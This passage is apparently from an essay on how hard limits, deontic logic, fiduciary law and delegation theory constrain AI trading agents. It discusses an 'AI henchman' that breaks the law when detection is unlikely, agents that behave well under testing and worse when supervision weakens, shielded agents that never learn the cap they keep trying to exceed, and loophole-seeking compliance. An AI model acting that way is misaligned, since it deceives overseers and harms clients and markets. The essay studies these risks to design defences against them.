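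That exception is broad. If the designer raises the threshold to 0.8, no order with a score of 0 on any signal can pass, because the other three add up to at most 0.75. Lavi's proof assumes that the remaining signals can reach the threshold without the failed one, and a designer who knows the range of every signal can set the threshold too high for that. But expected profit has no fixed upper limit, so if it has any positive weight in the score, a large enough expected profit will lift a forbidden order over any threshold.

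In Lavi's own example, which involves confidence rather than profit, a platform's AI system proposes to disable a user's account because of repeated automated flags, a resemblance to known abuse, earlier suspicious activity and a high confidence score. But nobody has checked whether a compromised device or a coordinated campaign of complaints produced those signals. A system that decides by score would disable the account. Under the Right-to-Act rule, the missing check blocks the action, so the program defers it, asks for more information or passes it to someone authorized to decide.

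Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, prove the same result for an agent that selects its actions by optimisation. If an action fails a hard condition, no valid solution includes it, so usefulness, cost and remaining risk affect only the ranking of the actions that pass. They also show how to combine several sets of rules. Suppose a firm lets an agent spend up to €5 million on shares, bonds and futures, while the client allows only shares and bonds, up to €3 million, and no trade without human approval. The combined policy allows only the instruments on both lists and keeps the smaller budget and every approval requirement, so the agent may spend up to €3 million on shares and bonds if a person approves each trade.

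Adding another rule can only leave $F$ unchanged or shrink it. Tripathi and colleagues also show that their combination is the least restrictive policy that satisfies both sources, so it restricts the agent only where the firm or the client does.

These proofs assume that the program has the correct facts. If a data feed still lists a downgraded bond as investment grade, the condition "investment grade" returns 1 and the forbidden order passes. Tripathi and colleagues bound the chance of allowing an unsafe action by the sum of the probability that the program has the facts wrong and the probability that it decides wrongly when the facts are right. The algebra addresses only the second probability. If 2% of bonds carry the wrong rating, a flawless rule can still let through forbidden orders in up to 2% of cases. In their evaluation, the program intervened on 94.8% of policy-violating events,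 and they cite misread facts when interpreting the rest.

### Acceptance sets and the price of getting inside one

Financial mathematicians have worked with boundaries of this kind since the 1990s. An acceptance set is the collection of financial positions that a firm or regulator is willing to hold. The risk of a position outside the set is the smallest amount of capital that would bring it inside:

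$$\rho(X) = \min\{m : X + m \text{ is acceptable}\},$$

where $X$ is the position's uncertain profit and $m$ is cash set aside. The portfolio in the earlier example lost €5 million on average in its worst 5% of days. If a firm accepts a position only when that average, after adding the capital, is no longer a loss, the portfolio needs €5 million.

In 1999 Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a sensible risk measure, and called a measure that meets them all coherent. A position that always loses more than another needs at least as much capital, an extra €1 of capital offsets €1 of loss, doubling a position doubles the requirement, and two positions together never need more capital than they need separately. Value at risk can violate the last condition, while conditional value at risk meets all four.

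Under the second of those conditions, a firm with enough capital can bring any position with a limited loss into the acceptance set, even if the loss is large. That is reasonable for market losses, but no amount of capital would make the insider trade in the table acceptable.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that capital also cannot cover much of the harm an AI agent can do. A single session with an agent might lose money, expose customer data and break a compliance rule, and there is no agreed way to measure all three in a common unit. Some of the harm is also irreversible, such as a payment that cannot be recalled. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

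They therefore replace the single capital figure with a set. A firm can add human review, make actions easier to reverse or remove a dangerous capability. Their risk measure is the set of all combinations of these safeguards that make the agent's remaining harm acceptable. The acceptance set caps the average harm in the worst cases separately for money, data and compliance, and requires the probability of an irreversible catastrophe to stay below a fixed tolerance.

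Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions and varied review and reversibility from 0 to 3 units each. About 53% of the combinations were acceptable. No combination with less than roughly one unit of review was acceptable, however much reversibility the firm added. The safeguards therefore follow a non-compensatory rule, because adding reversibility does not help with a payment that nobody can reverse.

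The simulation's numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on how the firm measures losses. Enough of both safeguards kept 99% value at risk within a $2,500 cap. But no tested combination kept the average loss beyond the 99% threshold within the same cap, because the rare catastrophes were too expensive. The "hard" limit also allows a catastrophe in one session in a thousand, or 500 in the simulated sample. A limit on the probability of a bad outcome still permits that outcome, whereas the admissible set in the earlier table excludes insider trading entirely.

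### Forbidden, permitted and expressly granted

Deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, makes these distinctions precise. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded its modern form in 1951. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that if $p$ stands for "the agent reports the trade", $\mathrm{O}p$ means that the agent ought to report it. The other two notions follow from O and the word "not", written $\neg$:

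$$\text{forbidden: } \mathrm{O}\neg p, \qquad \text{permitted: } \mathrm{P}p = \neg\mathrm{O}\neg p.$$

An action is forbidden if the agent ought not to do it, and permitted otherwise. We could also start from permission and define an obligation as an action the agent isn't permitted to omit.

The logic keeps what an agent ought to do apart from what it does. "The agent ought to report the trade" and "the agent didn't report the trade" can both be true, and together they describe a breach. The standard version also assumes that whatever is obligatory is permitted, which rules out conflicting obligations. (Real rulebooks do conflict, and some duties arise only after a breach.)

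Permission in this sense is weak, meaning only that nothing forbids the action, whereas a strong permission has been expressly granted. The difference matters whenever a mandate doesn't mention an action. Suppose a client forbids derivatives and expressly permits listed shares and government bonds. A corporate bond is then weakly permitted but not strongly permitted.

| Investment | Forbidden | Expressly granted | If weak permission is enough | If the agent needs strong permission |
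|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed share | No | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Share option (a derivative) | Yes | No | Blocked | Blocked |
| Units in a private loan fund | No | No | Allowed | Blocked |

Software engineers call the two designs default-allow and default-deny. A default-allow program permits everything the rules don't forbid, while a default-deny program permits only what someone has granted. Under default-allow, a mandate widens whenever someone invents a new product. Default-deny avoids this, but the agent will miss harmless opportunities until someone updates the list of permitted actions. An agent that searches thousands of instruments for profit is likely to find the gaps in a list of prohibitions, so default-deny seems safer for it.

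### Teaching a learner its obligations

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards and has no list of conditions to consult. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) adds obligations to such an agent without changing its reward. The main example is a drone that carries hazardous medical material across a city in high wind. The drone gets 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point in any other square of the map, and each move goes in the intended direction only 70% of the time.

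In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's drone example, the policy with the highest reward takes the short route over a children's playground almost every time. They impose an obligation to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. No policy can avoid it with a probability above 0.998, because there is always a chance that the wind will blow the drone off course.

Their algorithm starts with the highest-reward policy and calculates how small changes in the drone's choices would affect the probability of avoiding the playground. While that probability is below 0.75, the algorithm makes the changes that raise it fastest. Once the obligation is met, the algorithm makes the changes that raise the reward fastest. The expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120, and the probability stayed around 0.75. When they averaged the two directions instead, the drone avoided the playground almost always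 but scored slightly under 110.

This method comes with no proof that it finds the best permitted policy. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) prove the weaker result that a related algorithm ends at a local optimum, a permitted policy that no single permitted change can improve. The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the obligation and considers changing one decision at a time. It rejects any change that would make compliance too unlikely, and accepts one of the others only if it increases the reward.

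A local optimum can be far from the global optimum. Suppose a trading agent chooses a small or large position in the morning and decides at noon whether to hedge it. The agent is not allowed to hold a large position unhedged.

| Position | Hedge | Expected gain | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | €3,000 | Yes |
| Small | Yes | €2,000 | Yes |
| Large | No | €8,000 | No |
| Large | Yes | €6,000 | Yes |

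An agent that starts with a small, unhedged position can't enlarge it without breaching the limit, and loses €1,000 if it only adds the hedge. So it stays at €3,000, although enlarging and hedging the position together would earn €6,000. Makarova and Abbas saw this in an example with six states, where their algorithm got stuck below the best permitted policy. Adding random choices helped it escape, but under the harder of two obligations even the best setting reached the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. Getting stuck costs the client money, but the agent stays within its limits.

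The logic behind both papers defines an obligation as whatever every optimal policy guarantees, which is odd for anyone who wants to separate permission from profit. If the drone's only reward is for speed, the drone "ought" to take the short route over the playground. Makarova and Abbas avoid this by assuming a second, unwritten reward that represents the norms. They acknowledge that this is circular, since we might need the rule itself to say which behaviour that reward favours. Consequentializers have the same problem when they rank outcomes to match a prohibition. In practice, the algorithm never uses the second reward and takes the obligation as given.

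These obligations apply to a policy as a whole, so a requirement of 0.75 allows the drone to cross the playground in a quarter of its flights. Constrained Markov decision processes also restrict whole policies, but they cap an expected cost instead of setting a minimum probability.

### What a shielded agent doesn't learn

A shield is a program that checks each action at run time and replaces any that would break the agent's obligation with a permitted one. It can protect an agent that is still learning. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested one on 24 randomly generated 12-by-12 grids, in which the agent earned 10 points at the goal and 5 for each coin square, and lost 10 in a pit. They obliged the agent to keep its probability of avoiding every coin above 0.75, because this rule works directly against the reward.

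Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found that an agent that learned only from reward never violated the obligation while the shield was on. But when they evaluated the same policy without the shield, the probability that the agent would comply had fallen below 0.2 on average. The shield had kept the agent away from the coins, but the agent had not learned to avoid them on its own. This finding is for certain starting guesses about the rewards, so it may not happen every time.

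They then combined the shield with their method of alternating between obligation and reward. The agent's own probability of complying rose but levelled off below the required level. They suggest that an agent trained this way could operate without a shield and save computing time, but on these results it would still fall somewhat short of its obligation.

A trading firm could easily mistake a shielded agent for one that has learned to respect the issuer cap. The firm's records would contain no order above the cap even if the agent tried to exceed it every day. To tell the difference, the firm would have to log the orders that the shield replaced.

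### Obligations that must leave evidence

The limits that define the admissible set have so far all been prohibitions, which only remove options, so an agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing. Financial rules also require actions, such as identifying a client before trading for them. Kurz and Magg (2025), in *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance*, design a system for banks and investment firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland that handles both prohibitions and obligations. An obligation adds a step to the task and requires evidence that the agent has completed it.

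An option is feasible only if no active prohibition applies to it and every active obligation has acceptable evidence. The evidence must be a signed and time-stamped record that an auditor can trace to its origin. The system also stores a digital fingerprint of the record in a shared ledger, which would reveal later tampering. The agent picks the most useful feasible option, so it trades off speed and cost only among options that meet the rules.

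Kurz and Magg give the example of a large cross-border transaction for a client who turns out to be underage. The age rule is enough to block it, so the system skips the remaining checks, records why it skipped them and returns a reason for the refusal. If the client were an adult, the obligation to collect identity documents would apply, and the system would hold the order until it had the signed record.

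This works well for an obligation that comes before an action, since holding back the order gives the agent a reason to complete the missing step. It works less well for duties with a deadline. If an agent must file a report by five o'clock and hasn't done so, blocking its other outputs doesn't get the report filed. An agent can breach such a duty by waiting, so the system has to test "do nothing" like any other action. Kurz and Magg present an architecture but no experiments, so it is unclear how well it would work in a bank.

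### The cliff at 5%

Nearly identical actions can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Under a 5% issuer cap, an agent with €100 million may hold €4.99 million of a company's bonds but not €5.01 million. The extra €20,000 adds almost nothing to the risk, so it is unclear why it should turn a permissible holding into a breach.

Makarova and Abbas likewise ask why a probability threshold should be 0.5 rather than 0.51. They answer that engineers often derive such numbers from the failure rates of components and a wider argument about what is acceptable. A risk department can similarly estimate how much the fund would lose if one issuer defaulted. That estimate justifies a cap of about 5%, but it hardly shows that 5% is better than 4.9%.

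The better reply is that having a fixed limit matters more than its exact value. If an extra €20,000 is too little to matter at 5%, it is also too little to matter at 5.02%, and fifty such additions take the holding to 6%. A fixed limit prevents this and lets an auditor check the agent without repeating its reasoning. The agent also gives up little by stopping at the limit, since another €20,000 would be worth €360 a year at the shadow price of €18,000 per million in the earlier share example.

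The objection is stronger when the agent can't adjust the size. If a seller offers the bonds only as a block of €5.01 million, the agent loses the whole trade because of €20,000. A firm can deal with this without having the agent weigh the cap against its profit. It can let a risk committee approve exceptions, or write the exception into the condition itself ("at most 5%, or 5.1% for an indivisible block").

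An agent can also breach a hard limit without acting if its holding is just below it. If the rest of the portfolio doesn't change in value, a bond holding of 4.99% crosses the 5% cap when the bond gains only 0.21%, while a holding of 4.5% crosses it after a gain of nearly 12%. It therefore makes sense to give the agent a penalty that increases as the holding rises from 4.5% to 5%, and to forbid any purchase that would take it beyond 5%. The price view is right about the approach to such a limit, where the risk of a breach rises smoothly.

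### Is it irrational to refuse one breach that prevents two?

Agent A's refusal to transfer the cash is harder to defend. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Hogan quotes, describes this kind of restriction as one that is sometimes wrong to violate even when doing so would minimise violations of it overall. If the deposit floor matters, it seems that A should let as few accounts as possible fall below it.

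Nozick's defenders deny that an agent should minimise breaches of a rule just because the rule matters. Notes from Pomona College discuss a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. On Nozick's view, the sheriff may not kill, and no constraint requires him to prevent killings by others, so he faces one constraint and no conflict. Refusing to kill would be irrational if rights were goals, but on this view they are constraints. In the same way, A's floor applies to A's deposit and doesn't make A responsible for B's and C's deposits.

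*No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* attacks this defence by asking what an onlooker should hope for. The original argument concerns killings, but it also works for the three deposits. There are three possible outcomes:

- A refuses, and B and C breach: two breaches.
- A makes the transfers and they arrive: one breach.
- A makes the transfers, the bank delays them, and B and C breach as well: three breaches.

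An onlooker who thinks A ought to refuse should presumably prefer the first outcome to the second. Any reasonable onlooker also prefers the second to the third, by a margin of two breaches. The onlooker must therefore prefer the first to the third by more than two breaches. But the first has only one breach fewer than the third, so the onlooker's preferences are inconsistent.

A defender of side constraints can reply that onlookers need not prefer what the agent ought to do. The treasurer may be relieved to find one account short instead of two and still say that A should not have moved the money. This reply is consistent but uncomfortable, because whoever set the rule may hope the agent breaks it. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, argues that earlier solutions failed because they didn't separate two puzzles, only one of which is about rationality. So even if A's refusal is rational,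 further argument may be needed to show that it is right.

The objection changes if both future breaches would be A's own, because A can no longer say that they are somebody else's responsibility. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) points out that the usual defence does not cover this case, and replies that constraints apply to a particular agent at a particular time. On that account, A must not breach now, even to spare itself two breaches later. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* (2021) disagrees, arguing from consistency over time that people have a duty to commit the smaller number of violations now if that is the only way to avoid committing more later.

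How a financial agent should respond depends largely on why it expects to breach. If A will be able to comply tomorrow, it can avoid both breaches by complying, and if it forecasts that it won't, it is forecasting a malfunction. The right response is then to tell the treasurer or stop trading, neither of which requires a breach today. If every option tomorrow really will breach the floor, the 2021 argument is strong, and a rule that covers only today's action can lead A into a worse position than necessary. A designer can reduce the problem by testing both whether an action is permissible today and whether it leaves a permissible option for tomorrow.

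Companies also have a remedy that Nozick's sheriff lacks. The treasurer can let A drop to €9 million for a day, whereas no one can authorise the sheriff to kill an innocent person. If the treasurer agrees, the transfers are permissible and nobody has to choose between one breach and two. A still has to ask, but its argument that the transfers would reduce the number of breaches is a good reason for the treasurer to agree.

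## The view that a limit is a term of delegated authority

The treasurer could let agent A's deposit fall to €9 million for a day, but A could not, even if both had the same facts and did the same calculations. On the third view of limits, the transfer is impermissible without approval because A lacks the treasurer's authority. The company owns the money and has delegated only some decisions about it to A.

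Yang and Zhai point out that people who hand a decision to an AI agent also accept responsibility for the result, as car owners do when they let a program drive. A client who lets an agent trade government bonds has therefore accepted the risk of bad bond trades. If the agent buys oil futures instead, it exposes the client to a risk they haven't accepted.

### What counts as authority

Lawyers call the person who hands over a decision the principal, and the one who receives it the agent. The usual test of authority in the United States comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. An agent has actual authority to take an action if, when taking it, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the agent to take it. This authority covers whatever the principal has expressly asked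 for and the steps needed to carry it out.

Suppose a client tells a broker to replace €2 million of maturing government bonds with similar ones. The broker may choose the dealer and pay the usual commission, though the client mentioned neither. The broker may not buy shares instead, even with excellent evidence that shares will do better, because the broker's authority depends on what the client asked for. The broker's opinion of shares would matter only if the client had granted wider authority, for example by saying "buy whatever you think best".

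A trade can bind the client even if the broker had no right to make it. If the client had told a dealer that the broker could buy anything, the dealer could hold the client to a purchase of shares under the doctrine of apparent authority, and the client would have to recover any loss from the broker. The client can also approve the purchase afterwards, but the broker can't count on that, because clients are more likely to approve profitable trades than losing ones.

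The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so an AI agent can't be an agent in the legal sense. Its "authority" is shorthand for what its operator may do through it. An investment firm can't give a program more authority over an account than the client gave the firm, however well the program performs.

### Profits that a fiduciary can't keep

The law is strictest with fiduciaries, people such as trustees and company directors who must put someone else's interests before their own. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. He asked the landlord to renew it for the child, but the landlord refused, so the trustee took the new lease himself. Although he could not have obtained the renewal for the child, the court ordered him to hand over the lease and the profits, because trustees who could benefit from a refusal would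 have less reason to press for a renewal. Lord Eldon gave a more general reason in *Ex parte James* (1803), that in most such cases no court could find out whether the fiduciary had been honest.

In *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), the House of Lords applied the rule to people whose honesty wasn't in doubt. Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned part of a textile company, and he and one of the beneficiaries thought the company was badly run. They used what they had learned while acting for the trust to buy a majority of the shares with their own money. According to an Oxford University Press teaching guide, Boardman had written to the beneficiaries to outline his plans, and nobody objected. The takeover succeeded, and the trust gained £47,000 while the buyers made £75,000 for themselves, according to the encyclopedia entry *Boardman v Phipps*.

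Another beneficiary then sued for that profit and won, because the buyers hadn't obtained the fully informed consent of everyone concerned. The court let the buyers keep a generous payment for their work. The decision was three to two, and it is easy to sympathise with the minority, since the trust was better off and nobody had hidden anything. But a fiduciary who is confident that a deal is good for everyone can explain it fully and ask for consent, and the rule gives them a strong reason to do so.

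In 2025, the UK Supreme Court was asked to soften the rule. Three men appointed by their principal to pursue a business opportunity had pursued it for themselves and earned about $170 million. The trial court let them keep 25% for their work and ordered them to account for the rest, about $127 million (Blackstone Chambers, *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another*, 2025). They proposed a "but for" test, which would let fiduciaries keep a profit that they would have earned without breaching their duties (Lewis Silkin, *Supreme Court upholds strict fiduciary profit rule in Rukhadze v Recovery Partners*, 2025).

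All seven Supreme Court justices declined to change the law, though Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms fiduciary must account even for profits* reports that three disagreed with the reasoning. 4 New Square's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025) states that a fiduciary is liable even if the principal would have agreed to the profit had the fiduciary asked.

Trust law also generally prevents a trustee from offsetting a loss from one breach with a gain from another. Suppose a trustee makes two unauthorised investments. One gains €300,000 and the other loses €200,000. The trust is €100,000 better off overall, but it generally keeps the whole gain and the trustee must still make good the loss. English courts make an exception when both results come from a single course of conduct, as they did in *Bartlett v Barclays Bank* (1980), where one policy of speculative property development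 produced a profit on one site and a loss on another.

Together, these rules mean that a trustee can't profit by exceeding their authority. Suppose an unauthorised trade has a 99% chance of gaining €100,000 and a 1% chance of losing €100,000. If the trust keeps the gain and bears the loss, the trade is worth €98,000 to it on average. But the trustee has to hand over any gain and make good any loss, so the trade costs them €1,000 on average.

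Informed consent in advance removes the whole liability at no charge, even though the trade costs the same and carries the same risk with or without consent. The liability therefore can't be a measure of the trade's harm, which counts against the view that limits are prices and the liability is just a very high one.

The rules influence a trustee who cares about money. A trading program has no money of its own, so an order to hand over profits, like a fine, falls only on its operator. A program whose objective is the client's wealth would take the trade for its gain of €98,000 unless something else stopped it.

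### Why a principal would forbid a good action

Economists have worked out when a principal benefits from setting limits that will sometimes rule out the right action. *On the Theory of Delegation* (Holmström, 1984) describes the problem in a form that others still use. The principal chooses a set of permitted actions, and the agent then picks one using information the principal lacks. The principal can't vary the agent's pay with the choice. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) solved the standard case.

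Suppose the right share of a client's money to hold in equities is $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The manager sees $\theta$ and the client doesn't. If the manager holds a share $a$, the client's loss is $(a-\theta)^2$. The manager prefers to hold $\theta + b$ with $b = 0.1$, perhaps because the manager's fee rises with returns. If the client sets no limit, the manager always holds 10 percentage points too much, and the client's loss is $0.1^2 = 0.0100$.

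Now suppose the client caps the share at $c$. When $\theta$ is below $c - b$, the manager still holds $\theta + b$, and otherwise holds $c$. The client's expected loss is

$$L(c) = b^2(c-b) + \int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta = b^2(c-b) + \frac{b^3 + (1-c)^3}{3}.$$

The slope of $L$ is $b^2 - (1-c)^2$, which is zero at $c = 1 - b = 0.9$. With that cap, the expected loss is $0.008 + 0.002/3$, or about 0.0087.

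If the right share is 0.95, both parties would gain from going above the cap of 0.9 to that share. The client's loss would fall from 0.0025 to zero. The manager wanted 1.05, so the manager's loss would fall from 0.0225 to 0.0100. The client can't make an exception for this case alone, because the client can't tell when it has arisen. If the rule also permits a share of exactly 0.95, the manager will choose it whenever the right share is above 0.825.

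| Rule | Client's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Always hold 0.5 | 0.08333 |
| No limit | 0.01000 |
| At most 0.95 | 0.00888 |
| At most 0.9, or exactly 0.95 | 0.00889 |
| At most 0.9 | 0.00867 |

The plain cap is never worse for the client than no limit, because a manager at the cap is at most 0.1 away from the right share, while a manager with no limit is always 0.1 away. In state 0.95 the client does worse under the cap than with an honest manager, but an honest choice was never available, since this manager would have held 1.05 without the cap.

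The cap should be tighter when the conflict of interest is larger. A manager whose favourite share is 0.25 too high should have a cap of 0.75. If the bias reaches 0.5, the client does best to fix the share at 0.5 and ignore the manager's information. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extends the analysis to other distributions and preferences. It gives conditions under which a single unbroken range of actions is best, and shows that in other cases the best rule has gaps, so the agent may choose a low or a high action but nothing between them.

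The result depends on the client being unable to verify the state. If the client could verify it at some cost, the manager could ask for permission whenever the right share was above 0.9. Approving the right share would save the client 0.0033 per request on average, so a check that cost less than that would be worth making. The manager would have no reason to ask in other states, because an informed client would then approve less than 0.9.

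The case for a limit depends as much on the bias as on the secrecy, because with $b = 0$ the best cap is 1, which is no limit at all. A program with no fee to earn is still biased in the same way if it maximises return and ignores the client's need for cash next spring. The operator can at least estimate this bias by testing the program on thousands of invented cases, which is hard to do with a person.

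Delegation theory explains why a sensible principal would keep a limit that sometimes does harm. It assumes that the principal may choose the permitted actions and that the agent will stay within them. The claim that an agent has no right to exceed even a foolish limit comes from the law and ethics of authority. A client who set the cap at 0.6 by mistake would lose money, but the manager would still have to persuade the client to change the cap.

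### Narrow mandates for fund managers

He and Xiong (2013), in *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility*, ask why investors usually confine a fund manager to one market when a skilled manager could find good trades in several. In their model, investors can't see how hard a manager works, so they judge and pay the manager by results. The more markets the manager may use, the less investors can tell from the results about the manager's effort in the market they chose.

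In an invented example, a bond manager beats the benchmark in 80% of years by working hard and in 40% by idling. The manager would need €40,000 a year to make up for the extra effort. A €100,000 bonus for beating the benchmark is just enough, because working hard raises the chance of earning it by 40 percentage points, which is worth €40,000 on average.

Now suppose the investors widen the mandate to let the manager also sell insurance against a market crash. This earns a steady premium and beats the benchmark in 95% of years, but loses heavily in the other 5%. An idle manager who sells insurance will collect the bonus more often than one who works hard on bonds, so no bonus for beating the benchmark, however large, can make the work worthwhile.

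He and Xiong find that outside assets of this kind, with frequent small gains and rare large losses, make wide mandates especially costly. They conclude that managers should have narrow mandates unless they are exceptionally talented. The drawback is that when prices fall too far in one market, managers restricted to other markets have to pass up the bargain even when they see it, which may keep prices low for longer. Even if a manager is right that such a trade is profitable, investors can't easily distinguish that manager from one who sells crash insurance and makes the same claim.

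*Why Constrain Your Mutual Fund Manager?* (Almazan, Brown and colleagues, 2004) recorded whether American equity funds between 1994 and 2000 were allowed to borrow, buy on margin, sell short, or hold options, index futures and securities with restrictions on resale. Limits were more common in funds with more company insiders on the board, which suggests that investors use them where they expect weaker supervision. Heavily and lightly constrained funds earned similar risk-adjusted returns.

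This fits the idea that each fund has roughly the limits that suit it. It doesn't show that limits cost nothing, because the funds weren't assigned their limits at random. A badly supervised fund might have done much worse without its limits, and a well supervised fund might have missed good trades if it had been given the same ones.

### Authority that shrinks when the evidence weakens

A client can quickly lose its reasons for trusting an agent, but the agent's mandate usually stays the same until someone rewrites it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system that adjusts an agent's authority as the evidence about the agent changes. For trading, the system includes the Trading Governance Profile, a vocabulary for principals to state which actions the agent may take, with which instruments, up to what value and with how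 much human approval.

The principal sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and a control program outside the agent works out how much of that authority the agent currently has. The program checks whether each piece of evidence, such as a test of the trading model, is still valid and whether it applies to current conditions. A test carried out in calm markets is still valid during a panic, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. The principal's policy determines how far to reduce the agent's authority when the evidence no longer supports it. The agent can't raise its own ceiling or judge its own evidence, and a broker's willingness to lend to the account doesn't authorize the agent to borrow.

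In one test, Shajari kept the model, its instructions and its credentials fixed and changed only the state of the market. The principal's ceiling was $30,000.

| | Market conditions covered by the evidence | Unfamiliar market conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest order | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Trading with real money | Yes | No |
| Who releases an order | The agent | Someone else, after human approval |

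When the market returned to familiar conditions, the agent regained its authority. In another test, two principals with different policies faced identical evidence in unfamiliar conditions. The cautious policy allowed orders of up to $1,000 and no real trading, while the more tolerant one allowed orders of up to $5,000 and let real trading continue. The evidence limits what a principal can reasonably permit, but the principal still has to choose what to permit within those limits.

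Other tests covered simpler cases. The program allowed an order for a permitted share, but blocked an options order and an unfamiliar derivative that nobody had authorised. Replacing the agent's model reduced the agent's authority, because the evidence concerned the old model, while changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. In the last test, the agent's authority shrank after the program approved an order but before the order went out. The gateway compared the version number on the approval with the current one and rejected the order before it reached the simulated broker.

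These scripted software tests with a simulated broker show that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules would prevent losses. The author acknowledges that the program can't respond to a change it hasn't observed, and that an agent might behave better during evaluation than in use. The design also lets an agent earn wider authority through a good record, but the author has tested only the loss and recovery of authority.

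The system does suggest a way to improve on the fixed cap in the delegation example, where the client could learn the state of the world only from the manager. If the limit depends instead on something the client can measure independently, such as market volatility, it can be loose when the agent is reliable and tight when it isn't, and the agent has less opportunity to argue for an exception.

*JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) puts the burden of proof on the agent, in a system for organisations that share medical data. Before acting, an agent must assemble a proof of permission from the organisations' agreements and from statements by others, such as a patient's consent to the use of an X-ray by hospitals in the European Union. Anyone who sees the proof can check it. *JustAct* proves that no later statement or change of agreement can overturn a finding that an action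 was permitted at the time. A trading firm could use the same principle in an audit to check whether the client had authorised a trade when the agent made it, regardless of how the trade turned out.

### When the principal authorises wrongdoing

If permission comes from the principal, the principal can seemingly make anything permissible by asking for it. For example, if a fund clearly instructs its agent to trade on a leaked takeover announcement, the agent is fully obedient when it makes the trade.

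O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, answer that agency law has never worked that way, because an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. A principal can't authorise what the principal has no right to do. A contract to perform an unlawful act is unenforceable, and an agent who commits an unlawful act on orders is personally liable. The fund has no right to trade on the leak, so it can't pass that right on. The legal limit is therefore still a limit on delegated authority, but it no longer depends on the client's wishes.

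Human agents have their own reasons to refuse to break the law, such as conscience and the fear of prison. An AI agent may have neither, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build the refusal in. They contrast a law-following AI with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that serves the principal's interests. A henchman would avoid many offences, especially those that are easy to detect and trace, because liability would hurt its principal. But it would weigh the likely penalty against the gain, and would make the insider trade if the chance of detection were low enough.

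One proposal is for the law to place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. In the most sensitive uses, an operator might have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. A difficulty is that many offences depend on what the offender knew or intended. For the offence of obtaining property through a false statement, its proponents suggest it may be enough to require that the agent never make such statements. Courts could also ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

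The proposal claims less than its title suggests. Its authors consider central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law much more important than niche rules, and they accept that an agent might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power and are unsure about other uses, which would include most trading. A law-following agent would also have no legal reason to refuse a client's request for something harmful but legal.

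Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal half of the plan is workable. Spanish law already imposes duties on investment funds that aren't legal persons, and authorities can fine such a fund in its own name. A regulator could treat an AI agent similarly and take fines from a pool of assets set aside for it.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate standard for AI than its developers' values because democratic institutions make it. Hernandez Delgado's main criticism is that they give no technical reason to think an AI system will absorb the law more reliably than it absorbs values. An agent trained on the letter of the law may find the nearest action that the wording doesn't cover. For example, if a rule requires investors to report any shareholding above 5%, the agent could hold 4.9% and take the rest of its position through a derivative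 that the rule doesn't mention. If developers train it on the spirit of the law instead, it has to judge what the rule is for, and she argues that this brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

That last step seems too strong. Statutes often state their purpose, and court decisions and regulators' guidance narrow it further, so an agent trying to work out why a disclosure rule exists has far more evidence than one trying to work out what people value. The objection is also weak for rules that leave little to interpret, such as a list of shares the agent may not trade. It is stronger for a broad offence like market manipulation, where two trades can look the same and differ only in purpose.

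She also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during testing and breaks it when supervision weakens. This would undermine a client's mandate as much as a statute, so it gives no reason to train agents on one rather than the other. However, it makes a good test record weak evidence that an agent will refuse an unlawful order. She recommends tests designed to catch agents that behave differently in different settings, monitoring after deployment, and restrictions on what the agent can do.

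## Whether a reward function can express a prohibition

A consequentializer can rank every breach of a limit below every alternative that respects it, however much money is at stake. A designer who trains an agent by reward has less freedom, because the agent adds up its rewards and averages over chance. The designer has to put a number on each breach, and the agent will weigh that number against its profits. Whether suitable numbers exist depends on the kind of limit and on what counts as expressing it.

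The proofs use a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards, which is the agent's standard objective.

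A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $b$:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le b,$$

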